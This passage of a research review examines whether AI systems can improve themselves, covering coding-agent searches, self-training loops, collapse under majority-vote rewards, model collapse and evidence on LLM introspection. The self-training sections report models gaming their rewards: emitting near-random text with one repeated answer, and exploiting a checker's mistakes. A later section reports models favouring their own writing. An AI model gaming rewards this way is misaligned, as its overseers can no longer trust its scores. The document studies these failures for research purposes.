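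Darzi and colleagues also cite the Self-Improving Coding Agent of Robeyns and colleagues (2025), which improved its score from 17 to 53 per cent on a random sample of SWE-bench tasks. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, this agent always builds on its best version, as does the variant in the third row of their ablation table. The two experiments used different tasks and starting agents, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result complicates the case for archives, because a search can evidently make large gains without returning to weaker versions.

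### Informed changes without self-simulation

By the definitions used here, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes directed changes, because a model requests each change after reading the agent's code and a log of its failure. The system cannot see the language model's weights, although it depends on that model for most of what it does. In their introspection preprint, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place agents that open their own source files below the threshold for introspection. If that classification is right, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a counterexample to the claim that all changes a system makes without introspection are blind.

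Running a new agent on test tasks and reading the log resembles the simulate, evaluate and modify steps in the preprint, so a defender could argue that it amounts to simulating oneself. But the tests cover ordinary programming tasks, and the search adds each agent to the archive without first testing its self-editing.

The machine's changes aren't blind, so it provides less evidence about whether blind change must stall, but its ablations show that informed change can. In every version, the diagnosing model could read the same kinds of code, logs and test results, yet one version levelled off near 39 per cent and another hardly improved. The versions differed in which agent made the edits and which agents the search chose to edit.

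These experiments can't show how much the information contributed, because every version had it. A version that received only scores, with the same language model, parent selection and budget, might have done much worse, or it might have done nearly as well, because a language model's training covers a lot about what makes a good coding agent. An experienced programmer might have suggested several of the six edits behind the best SWE-bench agent without seeing any logs, such as retrying after a failure or replacing text without rewriting the whole file.

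## The same search with and without sight of its own workings

Researchers can measure how much a search gains from information about what it edits by repeating the search with some of that information hidden. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Meta-Harness*. Their proposer, the coding agent Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote scaffolds that another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used to classify texts. Labelled examples arrived one at a time, and the scaffold determined which ones to store and which to show the model alongside each new text.

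### Scores, summaries and full logs

In every version of the search, the proposer could read the code and scores of earlier scaffolds. One version gave it nothing more, another added summaries by a language model, and a third gave it the complete logs, including the prompts and the model's answers. The table shows accuracy on the texts used in the search, and the last column shows how many scaffolds did better than showing the model no examples.

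| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Better than no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With full logs, even the median scaffold beat the best one from either of the other versions. The summaries made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues think the summaries left out the details the proposer needed to trace a failure to its cause.

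The proposer could always read the code, so this experiment measures the value of a record of behaviour. Another comparison suggests that seeing past code and scores helped little without that record. With the same number of evaluations, the proposer wrote independent variations on a starting scaffold without seeing its earlier attempts. The median score was 34.0 per cent and the best was 44.2 per cent, about the same as with a full history of code and scores.

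The gains partly carried over to new texts. On a separate test, the best scaffold scored 48.6 per cent and the best hand-designed one scored 40.9 per cent. On nine other datasets, the best scaffold averaged 73.1 per cent against 70.2, so its gains came from more than facts about the original three.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a record of behaviour helps, but it has weaknesses. The medians describe the scaffolds within a search and don't show how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole search. The budget counted evaluations but not how much the proposer read. The logs also contained the texts, so the proposer could learn about the task as well as about the scaffold. Swapping in the log of a different scaffold working on the same texts, as proposed earlier, would help separate the two, because that log would contain similar facts about the task. None of the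 three versions included this swap.

### Six failures and a diagnosis

One run on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for agents, shows how the proposer used its logs. The starting scaffold scored 64.4 per cent. The first two edits each combined a bug fix with a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and the scores fell to 58.9 and 57.8 per cent.

The proposer then noticed that both versions shared the new prompt and concluded that it was making the agent delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept two of the fixes. The score recovered to 63.3 per cent, which supports the diagnosis. Three more edits to the agent's control code and prompt also lowered the score. The seventh version, the best of the run, left the existing code unchanged and only added a list of the available files and software to the start of each task.

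The proposer used a record of failures to work out which kinds of edit to avoid, which resembles Eurisko's analysis of its failed change to H12. The proposer's changes were therefore directed, but the first six all made the scaffold worse.

### Knowledge from training

A language model can also make informed edits without a record of what went wrong. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared a model's edits with random ones on a short program that checks whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, and a single edit had to fix them all. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a 3 in place of a 2.

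The success rate of random edits fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The chances of fixing each bug multiply, as they do when a random search crosses a valley. If a random edit fixed any one bug one time in 20, it would fix all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. The language model, which had 300 million parameters and was trained on programmers' changes to code on GitHub, could still fix all five, and its success rate fell only when the fifth bug was added.

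The comparison was uneven because the model had two hints that the random editor could not use. A comment in the program described what it should do, and the researchers gave the model the message "Fixed bugs". The model saw no test results or log of a failed run, so its advantage came from reading the code and knowing what such code usually looks like. The program was not part of the model, which corrected it just as anyone who knows Python could correct a misspelt variable in a stranger's program.

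The main confound in experiments that compare a language model with random mutation is that the model's advantage may come entirely from its training. If so, the advantage is not evidence that a system benefits from information about itself. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same model in every version, so prior knowledge alone can't explain the difference the logs made.

Lehman and colleagues also improved the editor itself. They used it to design simple walking robots, a task it had not seen in training, and then trained it further on the edits that the search had accepted. Later searches did much better, but the researchers retrained the editor only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether such gains would continue.

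### When repeated sampling does as well

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how well a language model can write programs from prior knowledge, with little or no guidance from earlier attempts. In the simplest method, the model writes many programs independently from a description of the problem, and the researchers keep the best. These proposals are blind by the definition used here, because the model never sees how an earlier program did. A second method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. The table compares both methods with purpose-built searches that choose which earlier programs to show the model.

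| Problems | Guided search | Independent samples did as well or better | Sequential samples did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| Ten optimisation problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Luck may have affected individual results, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem. But the overall pattern suggests that a good part of guided searches' success comes from knowledge already in the language model. Few researchers check this. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

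Hints from people can also help. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. The advice was about packing circles and included nothing about the program being revised.

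Gideoni and colleagues also found that a noisy evaluator can hide any difference between methods. They searched for scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. The scaffolds from every search, including independent sampling, scored over ten points lower on new questions than on the ones used to select them. All of them did worse than taking the model's most common answer over several attempts. If selection depends mostly on luck, the benefit of giving the proposer better information will be hard to detect.

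These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lee and colleagues. A language model's training may include good methods for packing circles, but it can't include how another model will misread legal cases when a particular scaffold chooses the examples. Logs should help most when general knowledge isn't enough to predict the failure. The machine-learning competitions fit this explanation, since independent samples did worst there and Gideoni and colleagues note that written feedback was important.

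### How much written feedback adds

The benefit was smaller in two other experiments that withheld records from an otherwise similar search. *JET* (2026) describes a search for better agent programs in which a judge gives each program a score and written comments. With the scoring method unchanged, the comments raised the average reward on new tasks from 0.661 to 0.687. Letting the judge's code evolve, and not just its prompt, raised the reward by 0.107, about four times as much, so in this case improving the evaluator helped more than giving the improver better information.

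*SelfSearch* (2026) comes closer to self-modification, because each revised agent makes the next round of changes. Removing the records of earlier rounds lowered its success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2.1 points with one language model and 2.9 with another. Having the first agent make every edit lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points. Both effects are about as large as the differences Darzi and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same search, so they could be partly due to chance.

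*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) reports larger benefits from recording how each part of a program performs, which made searches faster and more consistent and led them to better programs. But *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) points out another problem with comparing complete searches. A small difference in an early round changes every later round, so the final gap may have little to do with the feedback. The paper instead freezes a program at a chosen round, shows the planner different feedback about it, and compares the next plans.

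### Informed searches can stall too

GEPA, a method for improving the prompts in a language-model system, runs the system on a few examples and collects the model's reasoning, the output of its tools and messages such as compiler errors. A language model reads these and rewrites one prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt for further testing if it scores better on the same examples.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared it with other methods on six benchmarks, using the model Qwen3 8B.

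| Method | What it changes | Average gain in points | Average runs of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | 9.62 | 3,936 |
| GRPO | Model weights | 3.68 | 24,000 |

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, learns from scores alone. GEPA beat it on five of the six benchmarks but lost on competition mathematics, where it scored 32 per cent to GRPO's 38. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GEPA's written feedback, because the two methods change different things. With a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA gained 12.19 points and TextGrad gained 6.11. But TextGrad also uses written feedback, so this result doesn't compare search with and without it.

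A more controlled experiment kept the feedback and varied only which prompt the search revised next. GEPA normally picks from the prompts that hold the best score on at least one example, and it gained 12.44 points on four benchmarks. When it always revised the prompt with the best average, it gained only 6.05. In one such run, it found a single improvement and used the rest of its budget failing to refine it. The proposer could read the same kind of feedback under both rules, so a lack of information doesn't explain the stall.

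A search can also stall without selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies a language model that repeatedly edits a program with no selection. In one example, the program changed for a while and then alternated between the same two versions, even though the model could read the program before each edit.

### Reading a log and simulating oneself

None of these experiments tests introspection as Zhang and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a system to simulate itself and check its predictions against what happens, whereas a log records what an earlier version did.

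The proposer in the TerminalBench-2 run predicted, for example, that the list of files and software would save three to five steps on some tasks, and the new scaffold was then tested. But its predictions were about a program it had written for another agent, and it made them by reasoning in words, not by running a model of its own computation. The proposer itself did not change during the run.

The agents in *SelfSearch* edit themselves, but the experiment varied only their access to past records. The searches can improve by reading records that any other program could read equally well, so they don't depend on whether a language model knows things about its internal states that an observer couldn't learn from its outputs. This counts against the claim that a system's changes are blind unless it can simulate itself.

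### Faster search or a higher ceiling

So far, the evidence shows that records can make a search faster, but not that they raise the limit on what it can eventually find. In every version of the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the proposer could write any scaffold, so the logs didn't make new ones possible. With full logs, the proposer matched the final scores of two rival methods in four evaluations and finished more than ten points ahead of them on the same budget.

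That lead would indicate a higher ceiling in practice only if the other searches had stopped improving for good, and a few dozen scaffolds are too few to tell. The ranking of methods can also depend on the budget, as it did in an experiment in *Lineage Is Memory*, where the ranking of search strategies reversed at different budgets. A direct test would run the search without logs until it stalled and then provide the logs, but none of these experiments did that.

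Gideoni and colleagues got past one plateau by changing the problem rather than the information given to the proposer. On one mathematical problem, where lower numbers are better, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget.

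The finished agent is also limited in what it can do. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving agents many attempts at each task. A better scaffold might let an agent solve new tasks, or it might only make the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. If an agent solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten. Doubling its success rate per attempt raises that chance to 89 per cent, even though the agent could already solve the task.

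Kim and colleagues used the Meta-Harness method with full logs, so their results show what a search with logs can achieve but not how much the logs contributed. On 100 legal cases, the improved scaffold raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 25 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, its lead was only three points. The improved scaffold solved seven cases that the original never solved, and failed on four that the original had solved. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving cases that the original could already solve in some attempts.

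With the improved scaffold, the smaller model also beat a much larger model using the original scaffold by 16 points on a single attempt, but fell four points behind with 64 attempts. On hard questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, two improved scaffolds solved 70.7 and 73.2 per cent within 128 attempts. The original scaffold solved 70.7 per cent with the same model and 78.0 per cent with a larger one.

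Some gains did extend what an agent could do. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 82.5 per cent to between 88.9 and 92.1 per cent. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search query and did not find the article about him in any of 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just learned, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

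## Language models trained on their own outputs

The coding agents described earlier leave the language model's weights fixed. In *self-training*, the weights change because the model learns from answers that it wrote itself. A typical loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a set.
2. A judge, often the same model, accepts some answers and rejects the rest.
3. Training software adjusts the weights to make the accepted answers more likely.
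4. The adjusted model returns to step 1.

Although the model never reads its own weights, the training software does, to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the accepted answers. The changes therefore count as directed under the definitions used here, but they can only be as good as the judge's verdicts.

### The gap between judging and generating

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the model's answers. If training makes the model reproduce the kept answers, its accuracy rises by about the size of the gap.

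Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right. Another 30 per cent contain obvious mistakes, and the last 30 per cent contain subtle ones. The judge accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of those with obvious mistakes, but it can't detect subtle mistakes, so it accepts 80 per cent of those too. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, the mix changes like this:

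| After round | Right | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Gap for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 51.6% | 9.7% | 38.7% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 55.7% | 2.6% | 41.7% | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 56.8% | 0.7% | 42.6% | 0.3 points |

Accuracy can never pass 57.1 per cent. The judge is as good as it was at the start, but the model no longer makes the mistakes that the judge can detect. Subtle mistakes have become more common because training reinforces them along with the right answers. Giving the model complete knowledge of its weights would not raise this limit unless it also helped the judge recognise subtle mistakes.

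Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all model sizes. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to find the right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find it in many.

The gap depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 per cent, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't reason well enough even to check a solution, which is much easier than finding one.

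### What has changed since Self-Refine

The threshold argument started from the observation that models soon stop improving when they revise their own answers. Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which involved no training, was one example. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models without outside feedback could not correct their reasoning errors and often made their answers worse. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence of a general limit on self-improvement.

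Researchers have since trained models on their own corrections, with better results. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They had the model revise the answers it judged wrong, then trained it on pairs of rejected and accepted answers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 reached 52.8 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 53.6 per cent when the researchers supplied the true verdicts. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 42.2 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent with true verdicts.

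A capable enough model can now correct itself well enough to learn from the corrections, at least on one kind of puzzle. Self-criticism without training or outside checks still seems to stall. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over those rounds, but a single verification step in the third round made it rise again.

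### Majority votes that end in collapse

When no one knows the right answers, a common substitute is a majority vote. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared this with training on the true answers, using about 17,400 competition mathematics problems.

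At first, accuracy on separate tests rose as quickly when the model was trained on majority votes as when it was trained on true answers. Accuracy with majority votes peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept bringing gradual gains. By the end, the model trained on majority votes wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned close to the maximum reward because its answers almost always matched the majority vote.

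In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. One reward led to very short answers and two others to repetitive ones. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They explain the pattern as *sharpening*, which makes the model more confident in answers it already preferred. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree with the majority. If training fully optimised the reward for one round, the share would rise to

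$$p' = \frac{cp}{cp + 1 - p}$$

where $c$ is greater than 1 and depends on how freely training lets the model change. With $c = 2$, a majority of 60 per cent grows to 75 per cent, then 86, then 92. The formula is the same whether the majority is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it just became more certain.

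These runs fit the description "converges to suboptimal fixed points or degrades" better than almost any other case. But when Shafayat and colleagues changed only the source of the reward, the collapse disappeared, so the failure came from the evaluator. Schaul argues more generally that reinforcement learning can correct behaviour in response to feedback but can't correct the feedback itself.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

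He and colleagues also found that collapse depended on the number of training problems. Training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the reward. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour only locally.

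Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the weights that all the problems share. Suppose each problem has two possible answers. The model's preference on problem $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is common to all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the common part. With $N$ problems, training changes the preference at the rate

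$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the push towards the current majority answer, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term strengthens the preference on one problem and weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term moves every problem towards the same answer and doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

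If the preferences start out balanced, the average push is zero. Sampling noise soon creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as the model is undecided on most problems. With few problems, the model settles on separate answers before the imbalance matters. Above a critical number, the common push wins and every problem ends up with the same answer. That number is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

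where $\delta$ is the size of the first imbalance and $G$ is larger the less certain the model is at the start. If $\delta$ is 0.001, $G$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, collapse begins at about 345 problems. Halving $\lambda$ raises this to about 1,380.

Ding's simulations matched the theory. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, predictions based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The theory also covers only one kind of failure, and it does not depend on whether the model can simulate itself.

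### When the model also writes the problems

Some loops need no outside supply of problems because one copy of the model, the questioner, writes them for another copy, the solver. In R-Zero, a 2025 loop of this kind, the questioner gets the highest reward when the solver's answers are evenly split. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters and looked for the causes of its decline.

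Many of the problems had no valid answer, for example because they left out a condition or contained a contradiction. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it kept problems on which the solver's answers partly disagreed, and faulty problems tend to produce disagreement. Of the problems that passed the filter in round five, 28 per cent were valid.

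To test whether faulty problems did harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 problems. Both sets included the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were faulty in one set, while the other set used versions that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had repaired. Across seven mathematics tests, the model averaged 49.9 per cent after training on the repaired set and 46.5 per cent after training on the faulty set.

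The problems also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalised similar wording, but the questioner could reword the same problem, and the penalty split the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, which penalises faulty and repeated problems. The solver first learns to recognise faulty problems from GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts. A fixed copy of the original model also compares each new problem with eight others and rejects it if any of them is of the same type. A new problem has a 43 per cent chance of passing ($0.9^8$) if 10 per cent of the problems are of its type, but only a 6 per cent chance if 30 per cent are.

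The table compares R-Zero and R-Quest with two other loops. One is the basic loop of Qi and colleagues, in which the 4-billion-parameter Gemma judged its answers without revising them. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes the other, a self-training loop for geospatial reasoning. R-Zero and R-Quest share the same tests, and the other two loops each have their own.

| Loop | Rounds | Highest accuracy | At the end | Likely limit |
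|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 10 | 49.1% in round 3 | 34.6%, down from 46.2% before training | Faulty and repeated problems |
| R-Quest | 10 | 51.9% in round 10 | At its peak | None reached |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 44.1% in round 3 | At its peak, up from 31.0% before training | Errors in its own verdicts |
| RemoteZero | 6 | 71.3% in round 6 | Last round added 0.5 points | Fixed set of training data |

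R-Quest needed outside help only before the ten rounds began. That preparation raised accuracy by less than one point, so most of the gain came from the loop itself. Its solver learned to find faults in problems, not in its own weights or reasoning. Ten rounds and a gain of under six points don't show that the process could continue indefinitely, but they do show that R-Zero's decline could be remedied without introspection.

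More data may also help. *RemoteZero* reports that accuracy rose again when the researchers kept adding data, and attributes the earlier plateau mainly to the fixed supply of training data. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), however, search agents that trained on problems from their own questioner gained little or nothing after the early rounds.

### Changing only the judge

Qi and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the controlled test proposed at the start. After one round of self-training, their smaller Gemma model solved 40.7 per cent of the puzzles. A second round raised this to at most 43.3 per cent when the model used its own verdicts, depending on how strict the judge was, and to 53.2 per cent when it used true verdicts. Both versions of the second round started from the same weights and used the same puzzles, so the model could still learn much more when the verdicts improved.

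An experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A system had to discover a hidden rule. When it trained on evidence it had generated itself, its accuracy barely changed, ending at about 54 per cent. With independent checks on randomly chosen cases, it reached 99 per cent. Both versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a system that checked only for inconsistencies in its own beliefs would not have detected its errors.

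The judge doesn't have to be a separate system if checking is much easier than answering. He and colleagues trained models on a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Models that checked their own solutions kept improving, without the collapse seen with confidence rewards. Around step 200, the model began to exploit the checker's mistakes but then recovered. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60 per cent accuracy and passed 80 per cent.

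### Model collapse and the original data

The term *model collapse* usually refers to a different process, in which each new model learns from text written by earlier ones and the text becomes less varied. It can happen without a judge or reward. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024.

Models can lose rare facts by chance alone. Suppose 1 per cent of documents mention a particular fact, and a model learns from 100 documents chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact. If none does, the model never writes about it, and a successor that learns only from the model's output can't recover it. Other rare facts disappear in the same way.

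The obvious remedy is to keep the original documents. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that collapse results from replacing real data with synthetic data, and that errors stay bounded when each generation adds synthetic data to all the earlier data. In the example, every new model would have another chance to learn the fact. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a tiny share of synthetic data could keep a model from improving further as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, since errors can stay bounded without shrinking. Filtering can also help, and Song and colleagues cite work showing that a reliable verifier can prevent the decline.

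Zhang and colleagues cite model collapse as an obstacle to self-improvement, but also call it an independent bottleneck that would affect "even a theoretically perfect self-model". If so, collapse is weak evidence that a lack of introspection causes systems to stall, because a model that understood itself perfectly would still lose facts missing from its training data.

### Do language models have privileged self-knowledge?

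The threshold argument also assumes that current models can't introspect in the required sense. A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting, by repeating what people have written about models like it. Researchers therefore look for *privileged* self-knowledge, which an outside observer with the same evidence wouldn't have. The results below are taken from Zhang and colleagues' summary.

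Binder and colleagues (2025) found evidence of introspection in language models. They compared how well a model predicted its own behaviour in new situations with how well a second model, trained on examples of the first model's behaviour, predicted it. The first model was significantly more accurate, which suggests that it used information the second model lacked.

Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage in a test of grammar with 21 models. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives one measure of what it treats as grammatical. The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's answers to direct questions about the sentences. If a model could inspect its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but they didn't. In a related study, models could estimate their own *temperature*, a setting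 that controls how random their output is, but were no better at this than at estimating another model's.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because the tests cover different abilities. A model might have privileged information about how it will act but none about the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

Lindsey (2026) found that models such as Claude 4 have some awareness of concepts in their internal activity and some control over them, but this depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the network layer examined. Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported in July 2026 that models have an internal "J-space", which supports self-monitoring and several steps of reasoning before any output appears. This is evidence that models have more access to their own internal states than tests of what they say about themselves had suggested. But monitoring some of its own activity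 is a much weaker ability than predicting how a change to its weights would affect a model's later behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues call these partial abilities "quasi-introspection". The term seems fair given the evidence, but it does not settle how much the missing abilities matter for self-improvement.

### Does better self-knowledge lead to better self-training?

Connecting introspection to self-improvement would require an experiment that measures both in the same models. The review by Zhang and colleagues covers the two subjects separately and describes no such experiment.

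The nearest evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that self-training works when a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. They trained seven models using majority votes as rewards and counted the steps until almost none of the rewards were accurate, which ranged from 14 to 195. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

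A defender of the threshold argument could count well-placed confidence as a weak form of self-knowledge and take the result as evidence that self-knowledge helps. But an observer can measure a model's confidence from outside by asking it the same question many times. With only seven models, it is also hard to separate the effect of well-placed confidence from that of general ability.

Some forms of self-knowledge could even do harm. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models can recognise their own writing to some extent, and that the better a model is at this, the more it favours its own writing over text by people or other models. Such a model may accept too many of its own mistakes when it judges its answers alongside others.

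## What counts as sustained improvement

The self-training loop R-Quest was still improving after ten rounds, and most of Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations. Whether either is a case of sustained improvement depends on the definition. Four are common:

- Performance on a fixed objective rises at every step.
- Performance has no ceiling that measurements can detect.
- The system's ability to improve itself grows.
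- Gains continue after outside help stops.

The working definition for the earlier cases is closest to the last definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but much stricter one, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which growth speeds up while all outside inputs stay constant.

Some definitions also include self-inspection. Ren and colleagues describe self-improvement as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own workings. By that description, bacteria can't improve themselves however fit they become, and the claim that self-improvement needs introspection is nearly true by definition. Their formal definition is looser and covers any update a system brings about in its own weights or scaffold. They also count the success-story algorithm as an early example, although the instructions in Schmidhuber's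 experiments never read the policy they changed.

### Three levels of self-change

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels:

- *Modification* changes a program without improving it, as when software scrambles its own code to hinder reverse engineering.
- *Weak self-improvement* tunes a program but leaves its basic method alone. The early gains are large and the later ones smaller and rarer.
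- *Recursive self-improvement* makes a system better at improving itself. Such a system could replace its whole method, and do so more than once.

He wrote that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, and its improvements would grow over time. He knew of no working example in 2015. He also excluded gains from extra resources: a system that buys more memory hasn't become better at improving itself, though one that invents a faster kind of memory has.

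His third level combines a system's skill at improving itself with the size of its gains. The skill can grow while the gains shrink, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. A chess player may study more effectively every year and still gain fewer rating points than they did as a beginner.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and can also work on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program has its complete source code to work from, so a lack of introspection doesn't explain the stall. A more likely reason is that each pass preserves what the program does, so the faster version makes the same edits as the slower one in less time.

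### One run, several verdicts

Suppose the invented file compressor rewrites itself for eight rounds, and its score is the number of files it compresses per minute. Researchers fix its bugs by hand up to round 4 and then stop. They also test how well each version improves programs by giving it a fresh copy of the original program, allowing it ten edits, and recording how much the edits raise the copy's score.

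| Round | Files per minute | Change | Gain as an improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 8 |
| 1 | 130 | +30 | 10 |
| 2 | 150 | +20 | 11 |
| 3 | 145 | −5 | 13 |
| 4 | 170 | +25 | 15 |
| 5 | 182 | +12 | 16 |
| 6 | 188 | +6 | 18 |
| 7 | 192 | +4 | 19 |
| 8 | 195 | +3 | 21 |

The definitions give different verdicts on this run:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises at every step | No | It fell in round 3 |
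| No detectable ceiling | Unclear | Curves with and without a ceiling both fit |
| Ability to improve grows | Yes | The gain as an improver rose from 8 to 21 |
| Gains continue after outside help stops | Yes, so far | The score rose in all four unaided rounds |
| Recursive self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | No | Unaided gains shrank from 12 to 3 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | No | Unaided growth fell from 7 to 2 per cent a round |

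The first verdict depends partly on whether the compressor keeps its best version so far. If it had kept version 2, its performance would have stayed flat in round 3 instead of falling. But a rule that only forbids falls is too easy to satisfy, because a program that never changes would pass.

It is unclear whether the score has a ceiling, because the unaided gains of 12, 6, 4 and 3 fit two patterns. The gains equal 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and if that continued, the score would eventually pass any number, although it would take about 100 unaided rounds to reach 232. If each gain were instead half the one before, the score would go to 182, 188, 191 and 192.5 and never pass 194. Measurements that vary by two or three files per minute can't distinguish the two patterns by round 8. By round 12 the predicted scores are 203 and 194, so four more rounds would distinguish them. The power-law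 fits to Lenski's bacteria have the same problem on a larger scale.

The third verdict requires the separate test. The compressor was improving faster than before on the original program, and its own code had fewer faults left to fix, but an observer who saw only the scores would probably conclude that it was getting worse at improving.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Testing every version as an improver takes a lot of computation, so most searches for coding agents use an agent's own benchmark score to choose which one to edit next. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked how well that score predicts what an agent's descendants achieve. They call an agent and all its descendants a *clade*, a term from biology. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best agent in its clade by the end of the search.

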